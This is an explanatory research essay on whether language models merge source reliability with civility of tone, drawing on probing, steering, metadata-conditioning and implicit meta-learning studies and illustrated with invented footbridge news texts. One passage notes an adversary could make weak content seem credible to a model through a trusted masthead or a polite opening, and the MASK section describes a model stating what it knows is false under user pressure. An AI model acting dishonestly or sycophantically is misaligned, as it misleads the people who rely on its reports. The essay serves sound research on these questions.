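# Whether language models entangle source reliability with civility of tone

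## What would it mean for reliability and civility to be entangled in a model?

Large language models learn to predict the next word in text from many sources, including newspapers, forums, encyclopedias and comment threads. The unreliable sources are, on average, somewhat ruder than the reliable ones. A model trained on this text could learn reliability and civility as separate properties, or it could learn something closer to a single property, "good text", that combines them. Researchers call two properties of a model entangled when reading or changing one also reads or changes the other. No published experiment seems to have varied source reliability and tone independently and then measured both inside a model, so the evidence comes from studies that each answer part of the question.

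Suppose inspectors find corrosion in two of the eight cables of a town's footbridge, and the council closes the bridge on a Tuesday. Two local outlets cover the closure. The Courier's stories are nearly always accurate, while the Insider regularly publishes false claims. Each outlet runs one civil article and one rude one.

- The civil Courier text: "The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge on Tuesday. Its inspection report (page 4) lists corrosion in two of the eight cables. Thank you to the residents who sent us photographs."
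- The rude Courier text: "They finally shut the Mill Lane footbridge. Two of eight cables are corroded. It's on page 4 of the inspection report, which the idiots on the works committee have had since March."
- The civil Insider text: "Dear neighbours, we hope you are all well. People close to the matter tell us that all eight cables have snapped. Please be kind to council staff, who may not be free to discuss it."
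- The rude Insider text: "ALL EIGHT cables have snapped and the crooks on the council are hiding it. People on the inside told us. If you believe their report you're a moron."

A model that had learned reliability and civility as one property would judge the reliability of the civil Courier text and the rude Insider text well enough. But it would underrate the rude Courier text, even though that text has the right figures and gives the page number, and it would overrate the civil Insider text. If asked only about tone, the model might also score the rude Courier text as fairly polite because it looks like careful reporting. If asked to write an insulting account of the closure, it might invent snapped cables as well as adding insults.

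### What counts as reliable, and what counts as civil

"Reliable" covers at least four things here. One is an outlet's record, meaning how often what it publishes is accurate, which is source reliability in the strict sense. Professional raters usually measure it for a whole website. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* used two such ratings. One was from NewsGuard, a company that scores sites on nine criteria, including whether they publish false content and correct their errors; the study counted anything below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. The other was from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades factual reporting on a ten-point scale. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, compiled scores for 11,520 domains, and concluded that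 experts generally agree on which sites are better. Because the score attaches to the site, both Courier texts get the same score, whether or not they contain insults.

Sourcing cues are the signs inside a text of how well its claims are supported, such as the references to page 4 of a report and to "people close to the matter" in the examples. These cues don't always match the outlet's reliability, since a bad outlet can cite a public record and a good one can rely on anonymous sources. The truth of a single statement is also separate, because the rude Insider text would have contained a true sentence if it had mentioned that the bridge shut on Tuesday. How trustworthy a text feels can differ from all of these, since many readers would trust the civil Insider text more than the rude Courier one.

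At least one model treats some of these senses differently. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed news articles as images to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts both images and text, and varied the masthead and the quality of the sourcing separately. When they asked whether the source was credible, the masthead affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. When they asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, the answer depended on the text and barely changed with the masthead. A finding about "credibility" in a model could therefore concern the outlet, the sourcing or some mixture of the two, depending on the question asked.

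Civility also has several meanings, but it is usually measured as toxicity, scored by an automatic classifier. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. A comment can be unreasonable because of what it claims rather than how it is phrased, so the definition brings a little of reliability into a measure of tone. The service closes at the end of December 2026, so later studies will need another measure.

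Text can be free of insults without being polite. "Bridge shut. Two cables corroded. Use Station Road." is neither toxic nor polite. Warmth, meaning visible concern for the reader, is different from both politeness and the absence of toxicity, and the civil Insider text is full of it. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a therapy chatbot, which should be warm toward patients without being sycophantic, that is, without agreeing with whatever they say. Of the three qualities, warmth probably leads to inaccuracy most directly, because telling people what they want to hear is a way of being nice to them.

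### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A model splits the rude Courier text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often about thirty. At each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These lists are called activations, or hidden states in some papers. Each layer adds its output to the list it receives, so the list at any layer is a running total of what the model has computed about that token so far.

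A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. A list of several thousand marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space along which some property appears to vary. Suppose, quite unrealistically, that activations had only two numbers, that the model used the first for reliability and the second for rudeness, and that the four texts landed here:

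| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Civil Courier | (2, 0) |
| Rude Courier | (2, 2) |
| Civil Insider | (0, 0) |
| Rude Insider | (0, 2) |

The most common way to find a direction for a property is to average the activations of texts that have the property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. The rude texts average (1, 2) and the civil ones average (1, 0), so the difference is (0, 2), which lies along the rudeness axis and has no reliability component.

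A probe uses a direction to read. It multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results, so with (0, 2) both rude texts score 4 and both civil texts score 0. Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds some amount of the direction to its activations. In the version of Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the new activation is

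$$h' = h + a\,\|h\|\,w,$$

where *h* is the old activation, ‖*h*‖ its length, *w* the direction shrunk to length one and *a* the strength of the push. With *a* = 1, the civil Courier activation moves from (2, 0) to (2, 2), exactly where the rude Courier text sits. The model would go on writing in the Courier's careful way, but rudely.

Real extractions follow the same method with a few more steps. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted an "impolite" direction from OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They had the model continue twenty prompts, in five phrasings each, about an impolite character, and did the same for a polite one. A second model scored every continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that failed. They then averaged the activations over the generated tokens for each character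 and took the difference between the two averages. Researchers call a direction for a character trait a persona vector.

All this assumes that models store properties as directions, which is only approximately true. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which different properties have directions at right angles, so that changing one leaves the others untouched, and notes that real models rarely meet it perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker also tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the direction that best reads a property is not the one that best changes it. A good probe discounts directions along which texts vary a lot anyway, while steering works better with a direction closer to the plain difference of averages. So a probe that picks up rudeness and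 unreliability together is not yet evidence that steering would change both.

### Four claims behind one word

In its weakest sense, "entangled" describes only the data, meaning that rude text comes from unreliable sources more often than it would by chance. This implies nothing about any model. Keeping the properties separate can even help a program predict the next word, because the rude Courier text continues with a page number and the rude Insider text does not. Liao and Cao's result is a similar case. Media Bias/Fact Check notes that low-rated sites rarely use credible sources, so an outlet's record and its sourcing are correlated, yet the masthead barely affected the model's answer about sourcing. That result concerns answers rather than directions, and sourcing rather than tone, but it suggests that a model need not merge two properties just because they are correlated in its data.

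A stronger claim is that the two directions overlap. Researchers measure overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposites. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.751 between the directions for "calm" and "dependable", and suggests that stereotypes in the training text explain it. This is suggestive, but calmness is not quite the same as civility, and a character's dependability is different from a source's accuracy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) covers a closer pair of traits, "impolite" and "hallucinating", among the 53 it studies, but extracting two directions separately does not by itself establish the angle between them.

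Any high similarity could also come from the choice of texts. This can happen even in the two-number model, which keeps the properties separate. If the researcher has only the civil Courier text and the rude Insider text, rude minus civil and unreliable minus reliable are both (−2, 2), so their similarity is 1. A probe along that direction gives the rude Courier text and the civil Insider text the same score of 0. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction recovered from limited contrasting data may include other factors that happen to co-occur in those data.

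Even real overlap between two features' directions may have no effect. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) uses a measure of interference that is zero for two features that are never active together, whatever the angle between them. If a model used its rudeness feature only on comment threads and its outlet-record feature only on news articles, the two could point in the same direction without interfering by this measure.

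The next claim is that both properties feed one shared computation, a later step that takes in both and produces a single result. Activation patching can test for this: the researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures how much of an effect transfers. Liao and Cao did this once for a change of masthead and once for a change of sourcing. At layers 19 to 21 the two effects transferred almost equally well (0.76 and 0.75, where 1 would be the whole effect). They conclude that both signals feed one credibility judgement. They did not vary politeness, so whether it feeds the same judgement is unknown. Even when two signals feed one judgement, a model can still read each of them accurately. In this study, changing the masthead changed the credibility judgement but not the model's reading of the sourcing. A model could likewise judge the rude Courier text untrustworthy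 and still report correctly that it cites page 4.

Then there is behaviour: make the model ruder and it becomes less accurate, or the reverse. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, use "entanglement" for this sense only. They steer a model to improve one kind of behaviour and take the root mean square of the changes on all the tests of other kinds:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

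Here *y<sub>d</sub>* is the unsteered score on test *d* and *n* the number of those other tests.

Behaviours can be coupled in this way even when their directions overlap little. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changed others, across 67 behaviours and three models. Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a side effect, and similarity of directions explained at most 23% of the variation. For some pairs, the sign of the effect depended on which behaviour was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two directions cannot predict this difference because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

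Ogasawara and colleagues found an asymmetry between warmth and sycophancy. Steering against sycophancy cut the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5, while steering toward warmth barely changed sycophancy, which went from 85 to 84.5, though it was already near its ceiling. When they steered against sycophancy and toward warmth at once, warmth was 30 with the ordinary directions and 42 after they had set the directions at right angles. Because 42 is still far below 61.5, overlap between the directions accounted for only part of the coupling.

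### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

"Less truthful" can also mean either less accurate or less honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call a model accurate when its beliefs match the facts and honest when its statements match its beliefs, where a belief is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. A model that believes all eight cables snapped, and writes that they did, is honest but inaccurate. If it has the inspection report right but writes the Insider's story because a user pressed for it, it is accurate but dishonest. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so neither can be used to measure the other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no workable meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model believes.

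Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives claims 80% confidence, about 80% of them are true.

### Who needs the answer

The correlation in the text is enough to cause trouble for people who filter training data. A toxicity filter changes the mix of sources by deleting the rude Courier text and keeping the civil Insider text, regardless of what happens inside any model. People who detoxify a finished model, by steering or further training, need to know whether the politer model also behaves less honestly or expresses more confidence than it should.

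If a model judged reliability and civility together, the risk would be greatest for people who use models to judge sources, in fact-checking or content moderation. Liao and Cao point out that an adversary could make weak content seem credible by attributing it to a trusted outlet. If politeness also raised the model's estimate of reliability, an adversary could get some of the same effect from a courteous opening such as "Dear neighbours", without impersonating an outlet.

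## How could a model learn to link unreliable sources with rude writing?

A model can learn an association between unreliable sources and rude writing only if its training text contains one. Mosleh, Cole and Rand (2024), in *Misinformation and harmful language are interconnected, rather than distinct, challenges*, measured this association on social media. They collected 8,687,758 posts by 6,832 Twitter users who each followed at least three major political figures or organisations. Of these posts, 198,508 linked to a news site with a trustworthiness rating. They scored tone by combining seven ratings from Perspective API and a second classifier into one measure of harmful language. They also scored 14,617 headlines that Snopes and PolitiFact had fact-checked, including 10,672 judged false.

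| Comparison | Standardized coefficient | Share of variance in tone |
|---|---|---|
| Posts linking to worse news sites | 0.102 | 1.0% |
| Users who share worse news sites | 0.135 | 1.8% |
| False headlines against true ones | 0.190 | 0.7% |

The coefficients come from Mosleh and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them. A coefficient of 0.102 means that when a site's rating falls by one standard deviation, harmful language in the post rises by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With a single predictor, the coefficient is also the correlation, so its square is the share of the variation in tone that site quality accounts for, which is about 1% for posts.

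For headlines, squaring 0.19 gives 3.6% of the variance, which is almost certainly too high. Each headline is either true or false, and 0.19 is probably the difference in average tone between the two groups, in standard deviations, rather than a correlation. The reported confidence interval (±0.036) is about as wide as expected for such a difference, whereas a correlation of 0.19 in a sample this large would have an interval less than half as wide. The difference converts to a correlation of about 0.08, or 0.7% of the variance.

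Mosleh and colleagues warn that harmful language is a poor sign of misinformation. Most posts and headlines contained none, whether their quality was high or low, and plenty of accurate ones contained some. They advise against teaching people to treat harmful language as a misinformation technique.

Part of the link comes from the people who share news. Users who shared lower-quality news also wrote more harmful posts about things other than news, with a coefficient of 0.134. The tone of a tweet comes from the person sharing the link, and it may be much ruder than the tone of the article.

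### The correlation in training text

For a language model, the more relevant measurements come from its training documents. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined an open copy of the web text behind GPT-2, about eight million documents, and matched the news sites in it to ratings of factual reliability. Less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of documents that Perspective API scored as toxic, with a rank correlation of −0.35. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.1 for tweets, because it compares sites, and averaging over a site's documents removes most of the variation between them. Only 2.1% of all documents in the corpus counted as toxic, so for the great majority this measure of tone provides no warning of unreliability.

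The pattern also has large exceptions. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), an analysis of web-crawl text, found that adult sites and online communities were mostly low in quality and had the most toxic content, which fits the pattern. But it also found that news articles on sensitive topics could be high in both quality and toxicity. A report on a hate crime, for example, has to describe the crime, and a classifier may score that description as toxic.

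*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) looked at eleven groups of coordinated accounts and found no significant correlation between a group's toxicity and its number of misleading posts. The group with five misleading posts was among the least toxic, while the most toxic group had none, so a group can be high on one measure and low on the other. But the study is weak evidence against an average link. Its estimated correlation was 0.32, about the size of the *RealToxicityPrompts* figure, and with eleven groups a rank correlation must exceed roughly 0.6 to be significant.

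### How training turns a marker into a signal of reliability

A model could use such a correlation in two ways. After a rude opening, it could predict that false claims are more likely in the rest of the text. It could also learn less from the claims in rude documents, so that they have less influence on its later answers. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) produced this second kind of effect with ordinary training, even though it sounds less plausible than the first because next-word prediction doesn't require it.

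1. They took 4,000 famous people, wrote six questions about each, and replaced every name with a meaningless alias. Cleopatra might become "xyz", so that one question asks what xyz did and the answer is "Queen".
2. They wrote one-line definitions consisting of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". There were two tags, both random strings. For 1,000 people the first tag introduced the right name. For another 1,000 the second tag introduced a wrong one, so that abc might stand for Socrates in the definition while the answers about abc describe somebody who lived in Britain.
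3. In the first stage they trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on these definitions and most of the questions, all as separate documents. The only evidence about the tags was whether the definitions agreed with the answers.
4. In the second stage they continued training on definitions of new aliases, 320 with each tag, and no questions. All of these definitions were right, and nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.
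5. They then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions about aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, each with new tags, aliases and groupings of people. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference came from how much it used them when answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that one round of ordinary training changes how the model learns in the next. The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. They also found it in GPT-Neo and Llama 2, in a small model trained from scratch, and in an image classifier.

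When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third tag that it had never seen than with the reliable one. They could not explain this result, which fits poorly with the simplest interpretation, that the model learns to trust the reliable tag. When they trained the model on everything in a single stage, however, the reliable tag did lead to better learning than the unreliable one. Perhaps much of what the model learned was to discount the unreliable tag. If tone worked the same way, insults might lower a text's influence without courtesy raising it.

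It is also unclear why this happens. Each training example changes the model's weights in some direction, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the changes from a definition and from its questions were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. Learning such a definition therefore also helps the model answer the questions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a more abstract account, in which the model infers the hypothesis that best explains its data, such as "this source is reliable".

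Whatever the mechanism, it may be hard to detect after training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias, to predict which tag had introduced that alias. With definitions in the standard order, the probe did no better than guessing, even though the tag had affected what the model learned. A study of a finished model could miss this entanglement for the same reason, because rudeness might have reduced what the model learned from a document without leaving a record in the model that the document was rude.

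The tags in this experiment were random strings with no tone, chosen so that the model would have no earlier associations with them. The experiment shows that a marker can become a signal of reliability, but it didn't test whether tone ever does. It also used only toy data, and the paper recommends repeating the work on the text that real models train on.

"Reliable" here also means only that a tag's definitions help to predict other text in the training set, whether or not that text is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that conspiracy theories could gain credibility this way if enough documents support one another. A large network of rude sites repeating the same false story would count as fairly reliable by this standard, and rudeness would then be a sign that a document agrees with others.

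### What a correlation of 0.1 could teach

In the main experiment, the tag perfectly predicted whether a definition was consistent with the answers, but tone in real text is a much weaker signal of reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore varied the link, making a fraction α of the first tag's definitions right and the same fraction of the second tag's wrong. At α = 0.5, the tag carries no information, and the model ignored it, relying instead on whether each definition agreed with the answers. As α grew, so did the difference in how strongly the model absorbed the two tags' definitions. At α = 0.95, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the first tag more than right definitions with the second, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the wrong ones.

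A model that treated courtesy like the good tag would believe the civil Insider text over the rude Courier one. But α = 0.95 is a very strong link. When both tags are equally common, the correlation between tag and consistency is 2α − 1, which is 0.9 for α = 0.95. The correlation of 0.1 in tweets corresponds to α = 0.55, very near the point where the effect disappears.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a similar experiment with named sources. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each description was attributed to either "TechNews" or "BusinessNews", and the two sources always disagreed. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also showed which description was right. For the other 20, the researchers checked how often the model repeated the more reliable source's description.

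| How often TechNews was right | How often the model followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 |
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.60 |

So a source only has to be right three times out of four for the model to follow it nearly always, and the 0.60 in the last row shows how far the result can stray when there is nothing to learn. An accuracy of 55% would mean 22 chatbots against 18, which is hard to distinguish from coin tosses. Pretraining, by contrast, involves many millions of documents, enough to detect a correlation of 0.1 easily. Mosleh and colleagues needed fewer than 200,000 posts to narrow theirs to between 0.08 and 0.12. A large model could certainly learn the correlation, so the important question is how much it would use it.

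If rudeness were only weakly correlated with unreliability, an ideal learner would give it little weight. Suppose that half of all texts are reliable, half are rude, and 55% of the rude ones are unreliable. Suppose also that reliable texts cite a page of a report four times as often as unreliable ones. The citation alone raises the chance that the rude Courier text is reliable from 50% to 80%. Rudeness then multiplies the odds by 9/11, which lowers the chance to 77%. If anonymous sourcing alone gives the civil Insider text a 20% chance of being reliable, civility raises it to 23%. These small adjustments would be correct inferences from the data, and few people would call them a fault in the model.

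If a model links the two properties much more strongly than this, something other than the average correlation between texts must be responsible. One possible explanation is that the model groups texts by their apparent origin and so learns from the correlation between sites, which is larger. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models do roughly this, inferring what kind of writer produced a text and grouping truthful writers together because they share beliefs and a similar style. In its example, the BBC and the New York Times fall into one group partly because both write formally. A model could then treat a formal text with false claims as more credible because it resembles that group's writing. The paper gives evidence that models represent something like a truthful persona, but it leaves open whether that persona tracks truth or only surface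 features that go with truthful text.

A model could also learn the link from extremely rude pages. A page full of slurs may be strong evidence that a source is unreliable, even though a mild insult is only weak evidence. *RealToxicityPrompts* found that at least 3% of its documents came from links shared on Reddit communities that the site had banned or restricted, and these were far more toxic than the rest. A model could learn a strong association from such pages and then apply a weaker version of it to ordinary rudeness, though no experiment here tests that second step.

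The link is harder to learn when the rude words come after the claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that implicit meta-learning largely vanished unless the name came last in the definition, after the tag and the alias. A tag that followed the name had little or no effect. Tone also often becomes apparent only late in a text. In the rude Courier text, the word "idiots" appears after the model has already predicted the two corroded cables and page 4. The capitals in the rude Insider text come at the start, so they are better placed to act as a marker.

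### Training with web addresses attached

Developers can also tell the model where a text came from instead of leaving it to guess. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address in front of each training document, for instance "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and trained the model to predict the document but not the address. They did this for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out for the last 10%, so that the finished model would also work without them.

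Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. It averaged 56.7% on ten question-answering tests, against 55.7% for a model trained the standard way. The standard method needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a later use of the technique in a large released model, whose developers put labels for content type, language, domain and source in front of the training text.

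Users can also steer the model by putting an address in front of a prompt. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 short passages with no prompt, and then more passages after the address of English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier scored the results for toxicity. With the Wikipedia address, the new model's output was several times less toxic than the standard model's output without it. The address also lowered toxicity in the standard model, though by less. That model had never trained with addresses in front of documents, but it had presumably learned the style of Wikipedia articles from the articles themselves and from other text about Wikipedia.

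The accuracy comparison is between 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content, and Fact Monster, a trivia site. The scores are the percentages of questions that the new model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Address in the prompt | Easy science | Hard science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
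| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Of the 7.3-point gap on common-sense questions, 6.2 points come from the trivia site's address and only 1.1 from 4chan's. A trivia site consists of questions with correct answers, so its address may mostly lead the model to expect that format. The 4chan address lowered all four scores, by between 0.6 and 2.9 points. Each score is based on about a thousand questions, so its sampling error is about 1.5 points, and the smaller drops could easily be noise.

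A model that represented accuracy and civility entirely separately would also become less accurate when the prompt named a rude site and more civil when it named a careful one, provided it had learned the facts about each site. These results are therefore not enough to show entanglement. People on 4chan write rudely and also get things wrong, so a model that imitates them well should do both. Changing the address in the prompt changes which source the model imitates, and this affects both tone and accuracy. The model still has the relevant knowledge when it imitates 4chan, because it answers better once the prompt stops mentioning the site.

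Gao and colleagues also measured toxicity with one address and accuracy with others, so their results don't show that the two change together under any single address. To find entanglement, they would have had to name a site that is rude but accurate, or civil but unreliable, and see the model get one of the two properties wrong. If naming a rude but accurate site made the model invent facts, the model's knowledge of the site could not explain the errors.

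Another experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that the model learns about sites mainly by grouping documents. They replaced every address with a random string, using the same string for all documents from one site, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. The words in an address therefore evidently contribute little to the gain. When they kept only the ending, such as "org", the score dropped to 56.2%. They suggest that the model may be learning to give more weight to documents from useful sources, which would be something like implicit meta-learning on real text. They also suggest that the labels may just help it organise what it reads, without treating any group as better. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

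### When source labels help and when they fail

Later studies in 2025 found that the benefit of labels depends heavily on the kind of label and on the prompt. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, placing full web addresses, quality scores or topic labels in front of the documents. Only the addresses sped up training. When the prompt included five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, against 46.7% for standard training. With no examples, the averages were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Adding a quality score to the address removed the gain. Fan and colleagues also tried the procedure of Gao and colleagues, which ends with a stretch of unlabelled text, but could not reproduce the improvement, possibly because they used different data and tests.

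The failure of quality scores seems to count against the idea that models learn a single property of "good text", because a label stating how good a document is should have helped if that were the main thing a model needed to know. But *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then showed that quality scores do help if they are fine enough. Scores rounded to three levels had no effect, while the same scores with an extra digit matched the benefit of addresses, reaching the standard model's result with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. So a model gains from detailed information about a document and hardly at all from a coarse grade.

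This is only mild evidence against a single property. The scores measured educational value rather than accuracy. The training text also came from a collection that excluded everything with a low score, so most of the rude and unreliable writing had probably been removed before training began.

*Beyond URLs* also probed the models' internal representations for writing style and document quality. Training with web addresses made both easier to detect. The style probe's task was to distinguish 13 Guardian writers. Because they share an outlet, and therefore a reliability rating, the probe must have used style differences unrelated to source reliability. The paper did not test whether the model represents style and quality together.

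In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to labels. They used artificial languages in which they knew the exact source of every sentence. Five yes-or-no choices determined the grammar behind each sentence, giving 32 possible grammars. Some models saw labels on half of their training sentences, revealing one, three or all five of the choices, while others saw no labels. The researchers then tested every model without labels by giving it the start of a sentence and checking whether it finished the sentence grammatically.

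| Choices revealed in training | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 83% |

Probes explained this result. After five tokens, the models trained with three or five choices revealed contained almost no readable information about which grammar they were in, while the model trained without labels contained a good deal. With longer prompts, most of the difference disappeared. A model that is often given the source seems to learn less about inferring it from a few words. This fits with the better probe results in *Beyond URLs*, which came from activations up to a hundred tokens into each document, by which point the text contains plenty of clues.

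This suggests that a link between tone and reliability may form most easily in ordinary pretraining, without labels. A model that never sees an address has to infer the source from the text, and a short text may offer little evidence except tone. The complete Courier and Insider texts contain figures, a page number or a phrase about anonymous sources, all of which should be stronger evidence than an insult. A one-line post reading "Bridge is shut, you morons" contains none of these. If models do use rudeness as a sign of unreliability, the effect should be largest on texts like that post and should shrink as sourcing cues accumulate or when the prompt names the outlet. This remains a prediction, because Higuchi and colleagues worked with grammars that have neither tone nor truth.

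## How can a test tell a shared representation from correlated data?

Even if a model represents reliability and civility separately, the directions found for them can overlap because the two are correlated in the texts used to find them. A small calculation shows how much overlap the texts alone can produce.

Suppose a model has one feature for reliability and another for civility, and that the activation for a text is their sum:

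$$h = R\,u + C\,v$$

*R* is +1 for a reliable text and −1 for an unreliable one, and *C* is +1 for a civil text and −1 for a rude one. *u* and *v* are perpendicular unit vectors. Half of the texts are reliable, half are civil, and the correlation between *R* and *C* is *r*. If *r* = 0.1, 55% of the reliable texts are civil, compared with 45% of the unreliable ones.

Among reliable texts, *C* averages 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, which is just *r*. Among unreliable texts it averages −*r*. The reliable texts therefore average *u* + *rv*, the unreliable ones average −*u* − *rv*, and the difference is 2(*u* + *rv*). The same steps for civility give 2(*ru* + *v*). The cosine similarity of these two differences is

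$$\cos = \frac{r + r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}\,\sqrt{1+r^2}} = \frac{2r}{1+r^2}.$$

For *r* = 0.1 this cosine is 0.20, even though the model keeps its features exactly at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A researcher who used random directions as the baseline would find an overlap nearly thirteen times the baseline and might well mistake it for entanglement.

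The overlap grows if one feature is stronger than the other. When the civility feature is *k* times as strong, the cosine becomes

$$\cos = \frac{r(1+k^2)}{\sqrt{1+k^2r^2}\,\sqrt{r^2+k^2}}.$$

| Correlation in the texts | Cosine, equal strength | Cosine, civility three times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Researchers often pick clear-cut examples of each property, which can raise the correlation in their sample well above the 0.1 found in tweets. *PERSONA* reports a similarity of 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable". Two perpendicular features of equal strength could produce that value if the traits had a correlation of 0.45 in the texts. Correlated data can also raise a measure of entanglement that takes the largest cosine between two sets of directions.

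The cosine also depends on how one measures angles. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, compute directions both in the ordinary geometry and after whitening, which rescales the space using the variation among the model's word vectors. In the two-feature model, whitening by the variation among the activations changes the cosines of 0.20 and 0.32 to 0.10, which removes the effect of feature strength and leaves only the correlation in the sample.

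A cosine of zero doesn't settle the question either. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that the readings along two perpendicular directions can depend on each other, as those along *u* and *v* do here. Forcing the directions apart doesn't help. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes directions toward right angles, but warns that too strong a penalty would probably produce random perpendicular directions that no longer track their concepts. More usefully, the paper compares how often facial attributes occur together in a photo collection with the cosines between their directions.

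### Balanced texts and conflicting cells

The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of civil reliable, rude reliable, civil unreliable and rude unreliable texts, which sets *r* to zero. The formula then gives a cosine of zero for separate features, so any substantial overlap must have another cause.

Equal numbers do not always protect a trained probe, however. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on a second property even when the first is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, meaning the distance between the dividing line and the texts nearest to it. Suppose that four texts have these values for reliability and civility:

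| Text | Reliability, civility | Score from reliability alone | Score from both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, civil | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reliable, rude | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Unreliable, rude | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |
| Unreliable, civil | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.41 |

Reliability alone sorts all four texts correctly, with a margin of 1. Giving civility equal weight raises the margin to 1.41, so training finds that probe instead. It would give a score of 0 to a rude but reliable text at (1, −1). Each combination of tone and reliability label occurs once in this sample, so the two are uncorrelated. Training still gives weight to civility because the borderline texts, with reliability values of 1 and −1, happen to have the tone that goes with their label.

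The four cells therefore need to match in difficulty as well as in number. The best way to do this is probably to rewrite each text in both tones without changing its evidence. Kumar and colleagues recommend this kind of pairing, though they note that how well it works is limited by how varied the rewritten examples are.

A researcher can also test a trained probe on the cells where reliability and tone conflict, such as the rude Courier text and the civil Insider text in the bridge stories. Kumar and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy there with that of a clean probe, which is trained on texts that all have the same tone. If the probe scores 60% on the conflicting cells and the clean probe scores 90%, their "spuriousness score" is 1 − 60/90, or 0.33. A score of zero would mean that tone does not reduce the probe's accuracy.

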